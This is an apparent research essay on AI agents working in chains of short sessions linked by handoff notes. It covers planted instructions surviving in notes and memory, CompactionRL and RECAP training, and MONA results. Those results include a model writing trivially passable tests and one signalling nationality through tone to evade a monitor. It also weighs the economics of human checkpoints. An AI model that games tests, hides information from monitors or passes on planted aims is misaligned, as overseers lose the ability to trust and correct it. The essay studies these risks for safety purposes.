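The results apply directly if a developer later trains a model on the chain's saved records, including the notes. That model usually has the same base as the one that wrote the notes, and transfer is best established in that case. Reading the notes for suspicious content would not be enough to rule out transfer.

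### What the safeguards cost

Since monitoring depends on readable notes, a developer could require plain language in a fixed format, with fields for changed files, failed tests and open questions. This leaves less room for persuasion and makes anything unusual easier to spot, but it can exclude a real observation that fits no field, such as the blinking lamp in Liu's experiment. Mem0 shows a similar tradeoff. By reducing each session to separate facts, it let in the refined planted text 77% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other systems, but it answered the fewest questions about earlier conversations.

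Limiting the length of notes would make it harder to pass on a detailed plan or a hidden code, but it would do little to keep a simple aim from being passed on, because an order to forward every invoice fits in one sentence. A limit can also severely hurt performance, since Liu's strongest model did far better when its notes could be longer.

Another agent or a person could rewrite each note before the next session reads it. Retelling diluted many of the aims in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, but some texts spread just as well after their content had changed, and text that agents copied word for word kept its content. Several of Yang and colleagues' memory systems also rewrite what they store, and the planted instruction often survived with its meaning intact. Rewriting also weakens legitimate rules in the same way, as an earlier section described. A rewriter that had the user's original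 instructions might know which orders to keep, but none of these studies tested one.

Adding a warning removes almost no information from the notes. It worked against texts that openly urged agents to spread them, but it may work less well against a false note about invoices, which does not look like those texts. A warning strong enough to make session 42 doubt every instruction in a note might also lead it to ignore a genuine one, such as one about a missing security approval.

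This conflicts with the earlier advice to save the full record of every session and let later note-writers search it, because a search could bring back any planted text in its original words. A harness could reduce that danger by labelling every stored passage with its source, so that a session can tell the user's instructions from the contents of an email. The labels would have to be kept in each summary, and they would not help against an aim that session 41 had written itself.

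## When training rewards the whole chain

If a developer rewards every session in a chain for the project's final result, training reinforces work in each session that helps the next. People may then run the model in short sessions even though each of its training episodes covered a whole chain.

*CompactionRL* describes a way to train coding agents on tasks that span several context windows. The agent works on a programming task until fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in its context window. The harness then prompts it to summarise the request, the files it changed, the errors it met and the work still to do. The agent continues in a fresh context that holds its standing instructions, the summary and its last two steps. It can do this up to three times per task. At the end a program tests the code, and that one result determines the reward or penalty for everything the agent wrote, including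 the summaries. The researchers chose not to grade the summaries separately, because a measure designed in advance might miss details that later work needs.

Each compaction is in effect a handoff, so a harness could run the trained model, end the session at each summary, and have a person review the work before the next session starts.

### Credit for early segments

Each stretch of work and each summary is a segment. During training, a second network called the critic predicts the final result from each point in the run. A token earns credit when the run goes better than the critic predicted, and the credit shrinks with the token's distance from the result. To save time, the method calculates credit for each segment separately and places the final result at the end of every segment. Without a correction, this would treat the first segment as if it had finished the task itself. The correction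 is

A′ = (γλ)^N × A

where A is the credit calculated within the segment, N is the number of tokens the agent writes in all later segments, and γ and λ are numbers no greater than 1 that set how fast credit fades.

Suppose a run has three segments: five tokens of work, a two-token summary, and three more tokens of work that complete the task. If γλ is 0.9, the method multiplies the first segment's credit by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, because five tokens follow it. It multiplies the summary's credit by 0.9³, or 0.73, and leaves the last segment's credit unchanged. If we ignore the critic's predictions, the fifth token gets the same credit for the success as it would in an unbroken run of ten tokens.

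In the real experiments, credit faded very slowly. The researchers set γ to 1 and λ to 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the length of the response. If l covers the whole run, the first token gets about half as much credit as the last. If l covered only one segment, a short summary would get almost no credit, and it would be hard to explain why rewarding the summaries helped. Without the correction, the larger of the two models tested scored 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 66.4%.

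### What the training gained

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved when both could compact. SWE-bench here means 200 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of hard command-line tasks.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
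| Reward on runs without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Reward across compactions, summaries excluded | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Reward across compactions, summaries included | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Ordinary training did not reliably teach the two models to work across compactions and left the smaller one slightly worse at it. The full method raised their scores by 5.5 and 6.6 points on SWE-bench and by 6.7 and 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Most of the gain on SWE-bench came from practice at continuing from a summary, while nearly all of the gain on Terminal-Bench came from rewarding the summaries as well. The method has since become part of the training of GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

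The larger model also did better on SWE-bench than a version trained and run in a single context of 160,000 tokens, scoring 66.4% to that version's 64.0%. But the chained version could use up to four windows of 80,000 tokens, so it could process twice as much text.

Summaries that training rewarded grew longer and more detailed, while unrewarded ones got shorter. In one run, a model trained without compaction reported an old database failure as current, although a later test had passed. After compaction, the agent kept debugging a fault that no longer existed and failed the task.

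Using a model that writes better summaries may provide much of the same benefit without whole-chain training. In the earlier comparison, where only the summaries changed, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 49.0% of SWE-bench tasks with one other model's summaries and 55.5% with another's. With its own summaries, it solved 50.5%. Switching from its own summaries to the better ones therefore gained 5 points, almost as much as the 5.5 points from training the agent on whole chains.

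### Scoring each summary directly

One result at the end of a long run is a poor guide to which summary helped. A bad summary in a successful run earns credit, and a good one in a failed run loses it. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a second signal based on how much each summary changes what the agent does next. They measure this as

D = Σ KL(P_note ‖ P_full)

P_note is the model's probability distribution for the next token given the summary and its latest step, and P_full is the same model's distribution given the history from before the compaction. KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. The sum covers every token the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the task.

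A summary with a low D earns extra reward. Training also pushes the agent's later actions, token by token, towards what it would probably have done with the fuller history. Both signals supplement the reward for the final result.

With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, success on a web research test rose from 58.2% under the final reward alone to 62.8%, and success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.8% to 51.1%. Scoring the summaries without training the later actions lowered the web research result to 56.7% and raised the SWE-bench result only to 47.9%.

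RECAP makes the learning signal more precise, but training still rewards every segment based on the final result, so the training episode is just as long. RECAP's extra signal also favours faithfully continuing whatever the agent was doing. If the agent has drifted towards the wrong goal, a summary that preserves the drift will score better than one that corrects it.

### What companies have disclosed

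Cursor trains its Composer models in much the same way. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the final reward applies to every token the model produces in a chain of summaries, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms this. In Cursor's own tests, the trained summaries halved the error that compaction caused. They averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for summaries produced with a long, carefully tuned prompt.

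In one task, an early version of Composer had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. It worked for 170 turns and reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000. Composer had learned to write a handoff note. The sample summary has a heading addressed to "the next assistant" and lists what the model built, which fixes worked and what was still broken.

Cursor may also have trained a model on long tasks and then used it for short ones. Composer 2.5, a later model in the series, did the workers' brief tasks in the database project described earlier. If Cursor trained it like Composer 2, its training rewarded results across several context windows, even though each worker had only a short assignment.

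OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". OpenAI had seen it work on a task for more than 24 hours. The announcement doesn't explain how training assigned reward, so the length of the training episodes is unknown. *AutoCompact* (2026) uses the final test result to train the model's decision to compact as well. A chain built on that method would let the model influence where its sessions end, which the safety proposal leaves to the developer.

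Much less is public about training orchestrators. Salle and colleagues mention that the developers of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, compared compaction with swarms of subagents as ways to handle long work. Cassano and Rush name multi-agent coordination as a future aim of Cursor's training. The simplest approach would be to reward an orchestrator for the finished project. The orchestrator's training episode would then cover every worker's session, even if the developer graded each worker only on its own task.

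### What the longer episode changes

In *CompactionRL* and at Cursor, the reward for what comes before a summary depends on what happens after it. By Carlsmith's definition, the handoffs therefore fall inside the training episode, and training rewards each session for its effects on later sessions.

Sessions in a jointly rewarded chain share one reward. This in effect sets w, the weight a session gives to another's reward, to 1 in the previous section's condition for helping, wpB > c. The ten-session scheme in that section required w to be above only about 0.26, so every session would now gain by cooperating.

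Developers usually want this, because it encourages session 41 to write a clear note. But the same incentive also encourages cheating that takes several sessions. Carlsmith points out that a model seeking reward only within its episode behaves more like a schemer as the episode gets longer. If the episode lasts a month, such a model has a reason to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process, provided the attempt brings it reward within the month.

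This is still different from having a beyond-episode goal. The larger model's whole training run in *CompactionRL* took 23 hours, so none of its training episodes can have lasted longer than that. None had more than three compactions. The experiments with *CompactionRL* and RECAP measured task success, efficiency and summary quality. They didn't measure whether the models cared about anything after the task ended, so they don't test Carlsmith's tentative view that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely.

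### Rewarding each session on its own work

A developer could instead grade session 41 when it ends, on the module and the note it leaves, and never revise the grade. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind. Ordinary training makes an agent choose actions that raise the sum of present and future rewards. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

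r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer does the looking ahead. In their formal model, an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary one does.

One MONA experiment resembles a chain of two sessions. A model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the first step checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, which rewards each step separately, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. Separate rewards improved real performance here because the final measure was faulty.

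A second experiment shows how grading notes can go wrong. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. A monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text.

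MONA removed this behaviour, but it returned when the researchers graded each summary by the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. A developer would have the same problem if they scored session 41's note by running a frozen session 42 and rewarding the outcome. The training episode stays short only if the reviewer judges whether the note looks useful without seeing its results.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to perform worse, since they can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Their example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match and experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think closer monitoring is enough. In a chain, the drop in performance would probably be greatest for early decisions whose effects appear late, such as the data format chosen in session 3 that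 fails in session 60.

Reviewing would also take a lot of time. Training the larger model in *CompactionRL* took 11,092 runs. A person spending 20 minutes on each would need about 3,700 hours, even without looking at each segment separately. Another model would have to do most of the grading, and the trained model could learn to exploit that grader's mistakes. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a note that flatters the reviewer. As described earlier, rewarding steps for seeming to serve a distant result could also teach a model to pursue that result.

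### How much performance is at stake

The best evidence that short-sighted training can produce a good chain comes from mathematics. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt a problem, summarise its attempt and try again from the summary alone. Training rewarded each attempt only for its own answer and did not reward the summaries. Wu and colleagues call this approach myopic and argue that it works because an attempt that gets closer to a right answer also tends to leave useful material for the next one.

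The model trained on attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. On problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, its accuracy rose from about 40% with one attempt's worth of tokens to nearly 70% with 32 times as many. With a budget of twelve attempts, it scored 66.3%, compared with 56.7% for the model before training and 60.2% for a version trained on single, longer answers. *QED-Nano* (2026) applied the method to writing proofs, using a frozen summariser during training, and found that training was faster and more stable.

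Each of these sessions could attempt the whole problem, and a program could check the answer, an advantage few projects offer. When the researchers cut attempts to 4,000 tokens, nearly half ended without an answer and the chain did much worse. In the code rewrite, tests of a single module could provide a similar check, but in a search for an unknown fault, most sessions would produce nothing complete to check. The comparison with ordinary training also doesn't measure the value of whole-chain reward, because the ordinarily trained model trained on single answers.

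Developers can also train the note-writer separately, without using the project's result. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) hid parts of an agent's history and rewarded a small summarising model when another model could reconstruct the hidden parts from its summary. This rewards accuracy about the past, regardless of how the next session goes. An unchanged agent solved 59% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with these summaries, 56% with its own summaries and 63% with its full history.

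Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, instead train a summariser on short continuations. They record how a frozen model continues from its full history for up to 1,024 tokens, then reward a summary for making that continuation likely. They give no reward for leading the model to a different continuation. On 64 multiplication problems, accuracy was 47% in one unbroken run, 73% with an untrained summariser and 82% with a trained one. On harder mathematics, training the summariser added less than two percentage points. Cao and Xie didn't include methods that train on final answers, so their results don't show what such a reward would have added.

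*CompactionRL* measures most directly how much it helps to reward the notes for the final result. Doing so raised scores by 1.5 to 1.9 points on SWE-bench and 4.5 to 7.8 on Terminal-Bench. The runs without this reward still rewarded all the other work for the final result, so dropping whole-chain reward entirely could lower scores further. A separately trained summariser might recover part of the loss. However, these tasks had at most three compactions, and in a project with a hundred handoffs, early mistakes have much longer to do damage before anyone sees them.

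## Whether competition favours unified long-running agents

A company can reward its model only for each session's own work and have a person approve every handoff, but its rivals may do neither. If customers prefer a faster or more capable product, the careful company will lose business or give up its precautions.

The argument that competition favours unified agents is that handoffs take time and money and lose information. A firm that removes them can charge less, deliver sooner or do better work, so others will have to follow. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known version of this argument, about AIs that only give advice and leave people to approve and carry out every action. Amdahl's law limits such systems, because speeding up one part of a process helps less as the slower parts come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the time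 a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

The agents in the code rewrite work for 500 hours in total. If every handoff goes to a reviewer who works eight hours a day at 80% of capacity, each handoff takes an average of seven hours to clear, which adds 700 hours over a hundred handoffs. Making the agents ten times faster would cut the project only from 1,200 hours to about 750, while a competitor with the same faster agents and no checkpoints would finish in 50.

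Reviewers may also stop contributing anything useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. The human partners contributed a lot at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to autonomous agents but expects the pressure to persist. Drexler, by contrast, argued that narrow services would win economically. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are already making their systems more agentic because users want it.

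Sessions in a chain already act autonomously, so Gwern's point about speed applies to the human checkpoints between sessions. It gives companies little reason to avoid fresh sessions that start automatically.

### What economic models predict

Economists have long asked why workers don't specialise even more narrowly than they do. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, answered that coordination usually limits specialisation before the size of the market does. A historian who studied only a few years would know them better, but would constantly need to consult specialists in the years before and after. In their model, net output per worker is

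B(H, n) − C(n)

where n is the number of workers, H their general knowledge, B the output per worker before coordination costs, and C the coordination cost per worker. A team should grow until the gain from one more specialist equals the extra cost of coordinating them.

People gain from specialising because practice improves their skills. Sessions of the same model all start with the same skills, and each session's learning is lost when it ends unless it is saved in the shared state. Becker and Murphy note that if the benefit of specialising does not rise with team size, a single worker is best whenever coordination costs do. A chain's gain therefore has to come from something else, such as a fresh context or a check between sessions.

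Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion from information theory. A message that an agent writes from its context cannot contain more information about the right answer than the context does. They gave single agents and teams equal budgets of reasoning tokens for questions that require several facts. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest. But the margins could be small (with 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and agents working in sequence averaged 37.6%), and the questions were short enough not to strain an agent's context. Under their theory, a team can also win if a single agent uses its context badly.

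Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model the cost of human checking. A firm can have AI do several steps in a row while a worker checks only the last result. They call this an "AI chain", but it has no human checks inside it, so "unchecked run" is a clearer name. If each attempt takes a worker time t to prompt and check, and the AI completes the steps with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

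t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer run fails more often but needs only one check per attempt. In one example, AI takes over a step that it gets right only 30% of the time and that a person could do faster. Leaving the step to a person would break up the run and raise the total time from 15.6 units to 35.4.

The model leaves out the cost of the AI's own work. The Bun rewrite cost $165,000, or about $10 per agent-hour even if all 64 agents worked throughout the 11 days. At that rate, a five-hour session costs $50, while a 20-minute review by someone paid $100 an hour costs about $33. Suppose two sessions each succeed with probability q, and a failed review means redoing all the work it covers. The sessions and reviews together then cost, on average, 2 × ($33 + $50)/q with a review after each session, or ($33 + $100)/q² with one review at the end.

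| Chance each session succeeds | Total cost with a review after each | Total cost with one review at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $238 | $272 |
| 80% | $208 | $208 |
| 90% | $185 | $165 |
| 99% | $168 | $136 |

The review in the middle saves money until the AI model succeeds 80% of the time, and costs money after that. If the agents were free, the threshold would be 50%. In Demirer and colleagues' economic model, a small improvement in AI can likewise make a firm suddenly reorganise its work, so firms could remove checkpoints that seem sure to stay when they switch to the next AI model.

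Their data on occupations and business processes fit part of this account, since people use AI for neighbouring steps more often than chance would produce. But the analysis combines steps where people check the output with steps where they don't, so it doesn't show that firms have removed the checks between steps.

### Two companies that removed handoffs

Anthropic's engineers had added context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because compaction alone did not stop it from finishing early. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not have this problem, so Anthropic concluded that the resets had become "dead weight" and left them out of its three-agent harness for building applications.

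The engineer who built that harness then tried to simplify it further. Removing many parts at once made the results worse and made it hard to tell which parts mattered, so the engineer began removing them one at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this process, and the new model no longer needed the sprints that had divided the work. Without them, the harness's main agent spent over two hours building a music program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

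The evaluator remained in use, but it now checked the work only at the end of the build. It still found serious gaps, such as a record button that did nothing and clips that users couldn't move along the timeline. Anthropic describes the evaluator as unnecessary for work the model does reliably alone, but worth its cost near the limits of the model's ability. In the two-session example, too, reviews become less frequent as the model improves.

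Atlassian, which makes workplace software, redesigned its Rovo assistant for a similar reason. The old version had an orchestrator that passed requests to separate agents for products such as Jira, its issue tracker, and Confluence, its document system. Each agent received a summary of the task and returned a summary of its findings. The orchestrator didn't receive the original results or error messages, so it repeated searches and had trouble recovering from failures. Atlassian also had to retune and test each agent separately for every new model.

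Atlassian's new version gives one model all the tools and lets it work for up to 150 steps. It scored 77% on a set of difficult questions, compared with 71% for the old version with updated models. In live use, a measure of user satisfaction rose by only 0.83%. Removing handoffs may not have caused this increase, because Atlassian also doubled the time limit to 20 minutes, allowed many more steps and added written guides for common tasks.

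Both are the companies' own accounts, and neither isolates the effect of removing a handoff. Anthropic's two applications were also different programs, so the drop from $200 to $124 doesn't measure the saving. Still, both companies had working systems with handoffs and found reasons to remove some of those handoffs.

### Why many handoffs remain

Very long runs still have to pass work from one context to another. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, points out that a 24-hour run will not fit in any context window developers currently plan. To prevent drift, Cursor had its agents summarise when they reached their context limits and rewrite their working notes often instead of adding to them. Cursor calls these "freshness mechanisms".

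Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents stores the full record of a run outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one can load the record and continue from the last event. This divides a long run into restartable pieces, like a chain of short sessions, but the restarted agent keeps the old objective and can read the full history instead of getting a limited assignment.

Atlassian's new assistant also creates fresh copies of itself when a question has several independent parts. Each copy investigates one part in its own context and reports back. Atlassian removed the handoffs between product specialists but kept handoffs for dividing up research.

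Fresh sessions can also be cheaper and more accurate. In the ledger experiment described earlier, Anchan and Sen estimated that a handoff reduced the chance of completing the next five transactions correctly by about 3.5%, while continuing with the old context reduced it by about 16%. (The handoff estimate is uncertain, and the reduction could be anything from zero to about 16%.) On the longest ledgers, the single agent also processed ten times as much input as the chain, because it reread its growing history at every step. Anchan and Sen predict that single agents will stay ahead of chains for longer as models get better at using long contexts.

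Dividing the work may let a system use more computing when a program can check each piece. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write code together with a formal proof that it is correct. A system that divided the proofs into smaller goals kept benefiting from more model calls, up to about 1,200. For an agent that worked through the problem in sequence, extra calls after about 22 were better used to start a second independent attempt.

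Handoffs also let a firm use cheaper models for part of the work. Cursor chooses a different model for each role, which made its database project much cheaper. Ganz and colleagues found that switching from Claude Opus to Haiku saved money but lowered quality somewhat, while starting with Haiku was usually a poor choice. But on the hardest tasks, starting with Haiku and then passing Opus a summary or only the files cost less than using Opus throughout and recovered 65–74% of the quality gap. That finding comes from only about 24 tasks at each switching point.

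Some customers may want a record of approvals or a chance to intervene. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that teams most often evaluated their agents through human checking, and that this was somewhat more common for deployed agents than in a sample that included prototypes. This evidence is indirect, because a team can evaluate an agent by hand without stopping its work at every handoff. Atlassian, however, plans to add checkpoints for human review to Rovo's longer tasks.

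### The price of each safeguard

Competition could lead firms to drop session boundaries, human checkpoints or short training episodes, and a firm can keep one of these safeguards while dropping the others. The burden of each safeguard is the difference in money, time and quality between the project with it and the cheapest version without it.

Handing work from one session to the next is cheap. Willison reports that the Bun agents reread 72 billion tokens of stored context, in addition to the fresh input and output mentioned earlier. Prices of $10 per million tokens for fresh input, $50 for output and $1 for rereading would give almost exactly the reported total of $165,000. At those prices, writing a 2,000-token note costs 10 cents, and having the next session read 50,000 tokens of notes and code costs 50 cents. If 3.5% of handoffs also force the firm to repeat a $50 session, each handoff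 costs about $2.35 on average, or 5% of the cost of a session.

The saving from shorter contexts may cover this. Rereading stored context would account for about $72,000 of the Bun bill, more than either new input or output. A firm therefore has little reason to remove session boundaries, although it may move them to wherever is most convenient.

**Human checkpoints** cost much more, and the penalty grows as agents improve. The table uses the earlier prices of $50 per session and $33 per review, and the same assumption that a failed review means repeating all the work it covers.

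| Chance each session succeeds | Cheapest number of sessions per review | Extra cost of reviewing every session |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12.5% |
| 99% | 8 | 43% |
| 99.9% | About 25 | 58% |

A purely commercial firm would still keep some reviews, because they prevent it from building on faulty work. But if agents became ten times cheaper and succeeded 99% of the time, reviewing every session would cost almost five times as much as the cheapest schedule. The result depends on how long a review takes. If half of the 20-minute review time grows in proportion to the amount of work under review, the 43% penalty falls to 14%.

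The delay from review may matter more than its cost. At seven hours per handoff, reviewing all hundred sessions adds about 29 days to the three-week rewrite, while reviewing every eighth session adds less than four. A firm could avoid most of the delay by starting the next session while the reviewer reads the previous one's work. If she then rejected one session in ten, the project would lose about three days of work. However, the session after a dangerous one could run for hours before anyone stopped it.

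The disadvantage of **short training episodes** is harder to estimate. In the CompactionRL experiments, some models were trained without rewarding their handoff notes for the final result. If retries were independent, these models would need about 3% more attempts per success on SWE-bench and 21–63% more on Terminal-Bench than models whose notes were rewarded. They still received the final reward for the rest of their work, so giving up whole-chain reward entirely could require even more attempts. Extra attempts also don't help with tasks that the weaker model never completes.

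Gwern gives an older example of what a company can gain from training on later consequences. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict the next video. YouTube replaced it with a system that learned by reward and took account of how each recommendation affected later viewing. A lead researcher described the change as YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

Competition probably puts the most pressure on frequent human checkpoints. Customers can see the delay, the penalty grows as agents get faster and cheaper, and a firm can remove a checkpoint by changing a setting. Firms are probably more likely to keep the occasional reviews that save money.

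Competition puts less visible pressure on short training episodes, but customers also do less to support them. A buyer can ask for an approval log, but cannot easily tell whether training rewarded a model for one session or a whole project. A developer that trains on short episodes also accepts lower performance in everything it sells, whereas a customer can choose checkpoints for one risky project. Some developers have already moved to longer episodes, though this is limited by the expense of running them and the few results they provide to learn from.

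### Making up the difference

A firm will keep a safeguard voluntarily if the loss it expects to avoid is at least as large as the penalty. If P is the penalty, L is the loss the firm would have to pay for, and d is the reduction in the probability of that loss, the condition is

dL ≥ P

For agents that succeed 99% of the time, reviewing every session of the rewrite instead of every eighth adds about $2,500 in direct costs and 25 days of delay. If each day of delay costs the firm $1,000, P is about $28,000. With $10 million at stake, the extra reviews would have to reduce the probability of the loss by about 0.28 percentage points to break even. If each day costs $10,000, they would have to reduce it by about 2.5 points.

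Liability can raise L by making the firm pay for harm to other people, and an insurer could charge less for projects with more checkpoints. Neither works well when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. A firm worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay only 1% of it, so its own losses would justify far too few precautions. Customers could also pay more for reviewed work, but they would do so mainly to protect themselves.

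A rule or agreement that covers all the main competitors leaves the cost in place but prevents firms from gaining customers by avoiding it. Rivals that it doesn't cover could still offer the same rewrite 25 days sooner. To deter violations, the penalty would have to exceed the saving divided by the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, for instance, the penalty for a firm that saves $28,000 per project would have to exceed $280,000.

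What regulators limit matters as much as the size of the penalty. A limit on session length would be easy to enforce from logs, but a firm could comply by restarting the same agent with the same objective every few hours. A limit on how much work can go ahead without review would cost more and achieve more, provided it also set a minimum time for each review so that firms couldn't comply with approvals that take seconds.

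A limit on training episodes would need the cooperation of far fewer organisations, because only a few companies train the leading models. To enforce it, inspectors would need the companies' training records, including those that show which later results affected each session's reward. The companies would give up capability as well as money, so the penalty for cheating would have to outweigh the value of having the best model.
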